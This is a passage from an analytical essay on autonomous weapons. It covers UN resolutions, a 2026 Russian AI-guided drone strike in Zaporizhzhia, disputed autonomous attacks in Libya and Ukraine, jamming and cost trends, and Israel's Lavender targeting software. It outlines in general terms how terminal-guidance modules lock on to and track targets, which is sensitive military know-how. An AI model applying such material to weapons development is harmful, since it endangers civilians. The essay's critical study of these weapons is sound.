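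### The General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. The second resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. The Assembly passed a third resolution on 1 December 2025.

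The UN General Assembly can also take up subjects that the CCW has left aside. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law and the UN Charter, as well as the law of war, apply to these weapons. Human rights law covers police forces, and the Charter limits when a country may use force against another, so talks there could cover Heyns's worries about repression and about wars becoming easier to start.

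But its resolutions are not binding, and a treaty negotiated there would bind only the countries that joined. Campaigners have won such treaties before. After the CCW failed to deal adequately with the weapons, willing governments wrote their own bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States and Russia have joined neither treaty.

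## Early predictions compared with the weapons now in use

On 6 July 2026, two months before the experts in Geneva adopted their final report, a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The explosion killed a student and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators say nobody was piloting the drone. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had sent it to that petrol station, where software chose the exact target, most likely a propane tank.

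Most of the technical predictions that people made before 2012 can be checked against this drone and the weapons around it. The predictions about jamming were fairly accurate, but those about shape, price and intelligence mostly were not.

### Soldiers, tanks and model aeroplanes

Film-makers imagined metal soldiers, while wargamers and engineers more often imagined robot tanks. Neither does much of the killing in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said drones accounted for over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. He had built up the country's drone programme and was promoting a new venture, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

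Ground robots are common at the front, but they mostly carry supplies. Russian drones have made the nearby roads too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Some also lay mines, evacuate the wounded or shoot, but they are almost never autonomous (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative in latest move*). A person drives them, usually over satellite internet. A Ukrainian outlet claims that one robot covered nearly 20 kilometres by itself (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*). In 1983, DARPA had hoped for a vehicle that could cover 50 kilometres by itself.

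Humanoid soldiers are still a plan. In September 2026, Fedorov announced a project to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months. He illustrated it with an AI-generated video of robots fighting in trenches.

Sheckley's watchbirds and Suarez's swarms were closer to the weapons now in use than the Terminator was. An attack drone is in effect a cheap missile with a camera. Nobody has invented the armour that Steve Jackson gave his robot tank, and a flying machine avoids most of the ditches and rubble that DARPA's vehicle had to recognise.

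One event in the ground war is relevant to the old worry about whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in 2026 that Ukraine had taken a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered, according to The Decoder. People had remotely controlled the robots in a similar attack in December 2024. If people also controlled them in the later attack, someone watching a screen could have recognised the surrender. An autonomous weapon would have had to recognise it without human help.

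### How little intelligence it takes

The aircraft in Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper had beliefs and reasons of its own. The software that guides drones in Ukraine has a much smaller job. In its most common form, a person picks the target and the software takes over for the last few hundred metres. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from a Washington research institute, describes a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that people attach to a small drone. In simplified form, an attack works like this:

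1. The pilot flies the drone by watching its video. The module marks objects it has learned to recognise, such as vehicles.
2. The pilot chooses a truck and locks on, and the chip stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. Near the target, jamming cuts the radio link and the pilot loses control.
4. The chip searches each new picture for the truck. If the truck has drifted left of centre, the chip turns the drone left.
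5. This repeats until the drone hits something.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 300 metres in 15 seconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 450 in that time, and the chip only has to find the same truck in most of them. It does not have to identify the truck's purpose or its driver. Because the pilot chose the target, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. It no longer fits that definition if the chip loses the truck behind smoke and locks on to another.

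Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). Ukraine had retrained publicly available AI models on its own combat data. Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government, and results must vary with the amount of jamming, but even half that improvement would be large.

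The Zaporizhzhia drone also did the pilot's part of the job. It compared the ground below with stored pictures to stay on course, then looked for a kind of object it had learned to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that it was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". As described, the drone did not need the judgement of Sparrow's aircraft or the continued learning after launch in Andreas Matthias's examples.

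Fulsang, who sold robots in the 1980s, was therefore right that a machine could be useful in war without understanding what it saw. But finding a propane tank is much easier than deciding whether the person beside it is a civilian, and nothing suggests that this drone could do that. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, so the three deaths did not result from a failure of recognition. The people who sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city endangered civilians regardless of what the software did when it arrived.

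### Which attacks had no human approval

Air defences such as Patriot have been firing without approval for decades. The evidence for drones is newer and much less even.

| Place and date | What reportedly happened | Attack without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Kargu-2 drones may have attacked retreating forces | Unknown |
| Near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, about mid-2024 | Ten Ukrainian drones searched for Russian soldiers and killed some | Claimed |
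| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | A Russian drone chose its final target at a petrol station | Documented, mostly by Ukrainian investigators |
| Crimea, 2026 | Ukraine tested systems that select their own targets | Claimed |
| Kyiv, 2 December 2026 | Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck the city | Unknown |

The Libyan case became famous in 2021 as perhaps the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. It rests on a few sentences by a United Nations (2021) panel of experts investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel described an offensive that forces of the Turkish-backed government began in late March 2020 against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data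 link to their operator.

This is evidence that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, was in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack by itself. Because the passage uses the word "or", remotely operated drones may have carried out all of these attacks. The passage describes what the weapon was programmed to do but doesn't identify a date, a place or a victim. The sources listed for the wider account of the fighting include confidential military sources, think-tank papers and social media commentary.

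An article in The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, read the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's report, those words refer to the forces' Pantsir anti-aircraft systems. The Verge did point out, as did Al-Monitor (2021), that the panel never said outright that the weapons had killed anyone.

The manufacturer's statements don't settle whether the drone attacked autonomously. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites the company's description of a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets. After the panel's findings became news, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company has reason to overstate a weapon's abilities in marketing and to understate them during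 a scandal. The drone also has a manual mode, and no outside party has shown which mode its operators used.

The claim about Chasiv Yar is more specific but comes from only one source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He says that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in what the developers called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed this and officially has no such weapons in service. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the test came well before March 2025, when Bondar still told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that killer robots were not in use in Ukraine. Fedorov has since said that Ukraine is testing weapons in Crimea that select their own targets.

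Zaporizhzhia is the strongest of the cases. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, with unencrypted terrain pictures and code listing the kinds of target to attack. Reporters saw two of these drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers shown in photographs were its own.

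The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence of a choice by the machine comes from the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian account. Neither of the two drones that reporters saw was the one that killed the three people.

Even if every detail is correct, diplomats could disagree about how to apply the distinction the experts' chair drew between a particular target and a category. People chose the petrol station, and the machine picked an object inside it. A government defending the weapon could say that the station was the target. This defence would be poor because the software decided where the explosive should go, but the chair's wording does not clearly rule it out.

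In the newest case, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guided themselves, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can also find and select targets. It is not clear whether the drones that struck Kyiv did so, which makes this case harder to judge.

### What jamming did to the pilot

Sparrow and Singer both expected armies to abandon their promise to keep a human in the loop when an enemy jammed their radio links. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this prediction so far, because both sides jam heavily and depend on drones.

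Jamming pushed people out of the last part of many attacks, as in the example of the truck, but it did much less to remove them from the choice of target. Valle (2026) writes in a Norwegian report, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that in June 2026 pilots were still flying drones by hand until the final stretch, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. A pilot who can see the whole scene may notice that the tank is already burnt out or that the soldiers nearby are friendly.

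Armies also found a way to defeat jammers while keeping the pilot in control. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Hardly anyone who wrote about autonomous weapons before 2012 considered replacing the radio link with a cable.

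The cable may not stop jamming from leading to autonomous targeting. War Room (2025) reports that both sides were already working on ways to disrupt the cable and moving towards AI targeting. Jamming can also lead to autonomy in navigation alone. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's long-range Geran drones can compare the ground with stored map images when they lose satellite signals. People may still have chosen the destination.

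The early writers mostly missed the danger to drone pilots as a reason for autonomy. Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot puts none at risk. Thomas Adams expected the speed of battle to displace people, but a drone flight takes minutes, long enough for a person to choose a target. In Ukraine, the danger to pilots and the unreliable radio link look like stronger reasons than speed to remove the pilot.

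### From $200,000 to a few hundred

The four Stanford students had listed expense as an objection in 1995–96, and the Prowler sentry robot of 1984 was supposed to cost $200,000. A small attack drone in Ukraine typically costs around $500. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million such drones that year, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Most of these drones were not autonomous, but their price indicates what the aircraft itself costs to build.

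The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, is also cheap, at a few hundred dollars. If a drone and its computer together cost $1,000, an army could buy 200 of them for the price of one Prowler, even before adjusting for inflation.

Better guidance can make attacks cheaper. At $500 a drone and a 15 per cent success rate, each hit costs about $3,300. If a $300 guidance module raises the success rate to 75 per cent, the cost falls to about $1,070. The saving comes from wasting fewer drones, and an army gets most of it even if a pilot still chooses the target.

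Hobbyists had understood by the 2000s how cheap the parts were becoming. Nvidia says it sells the Jetson Orin, a pocket-sized general-purpose computer, to students, developers and startups and does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile, with a manufacturing date of March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports. Export controls can slow an army that needs thousands of special parts, but they work poorly against small general-purpose computers.

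That does not quite mean anyone can build an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's developers had plenty of combat footage for training and units at the front to tell them what failed. Someone working alone has neither, though the footage may not be essential, since the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently trained on simulated images. Making the parts work together still takes practical knowledge, as Dennis Gormley pointed out, but volunteer groups in Ukraine now have that knowledge and are working to make such guidance systems cheaper.

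Armed groups have used cheap drones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small, human-piloted drones to drop explosives on cameras and remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border. Philip Alston had described guns of this kind to the United Nations in 2010. There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a weapon that selects its own targets, though such a case might be hard to recognise because a drone with no data link leaves no operator's log or video feed.

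### Tesla's bloodless war

Tesla expected machines to fight each other while fewer and fewer soldiers took part. Interceptor drones now hunt attack drones over Ukraine, but many soldiers still fight there. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that the war had killed up to 325,000 Russian soldiers and 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers. These outside estimates are uncertain because both governments conceal their losses, but the death toll is large even allowing for any plausible error.

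Civilians have not become spectators either. United Nations monitors verified more than 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025, the most since 2022, and attributed over 500 of them to short-range drones. Most of those drones had a pilot watching through a camera. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Human control is not enough by itself to protect civilians, because the operator may want to kill them.

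Tesla was right in the limited sense that a robot delivering ammunition replaces a driver who might have died. Ukraine's defence ministry gives this as the reason for using so many of these robots. But both armies still need people to hold ground. Farrell notes that even after an assault entirely by ground robots, Ukraine does not count a position as taken until soldiers stand on it.

### Software that proposes people

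Nearly all the early writers wrote about machines acting at the moment of firing. In Gaza, the most disputed software is used much earlier in the targeting process, and a person approves each attack.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an article in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that analysed surveillance data on Gaza's residents and estimated how likely each was to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and an officer had to approve each name before an attack. According to these sources, some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly checking that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

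At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, a little over five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked, because marking a person did not automatically lead to a strike.

The Israeli army rejected this description, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. In both accounts, a person approves every target. The accounts differ on whether the software was used to identify militants and whether officers really checked its output, and the army has not released records that would settle either point.

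Almost nobody described a computer that would go through the records of a whole population and produce a list of individuals to kill. The experts at Lucerne, who described computer-made lists of coordinates, and Manuel DeLanda, who warned about machines that advise, came close to foreseeing this, but they were thinking of trucks and missiles.

Lavender does not fire anything, so it is not a weapon under the Pentagon's definition. An army that uses it can truthfully say that a human is in the loop, even if that person has 20 seconds to decide and no grounds for the decision except those the computer supplies.
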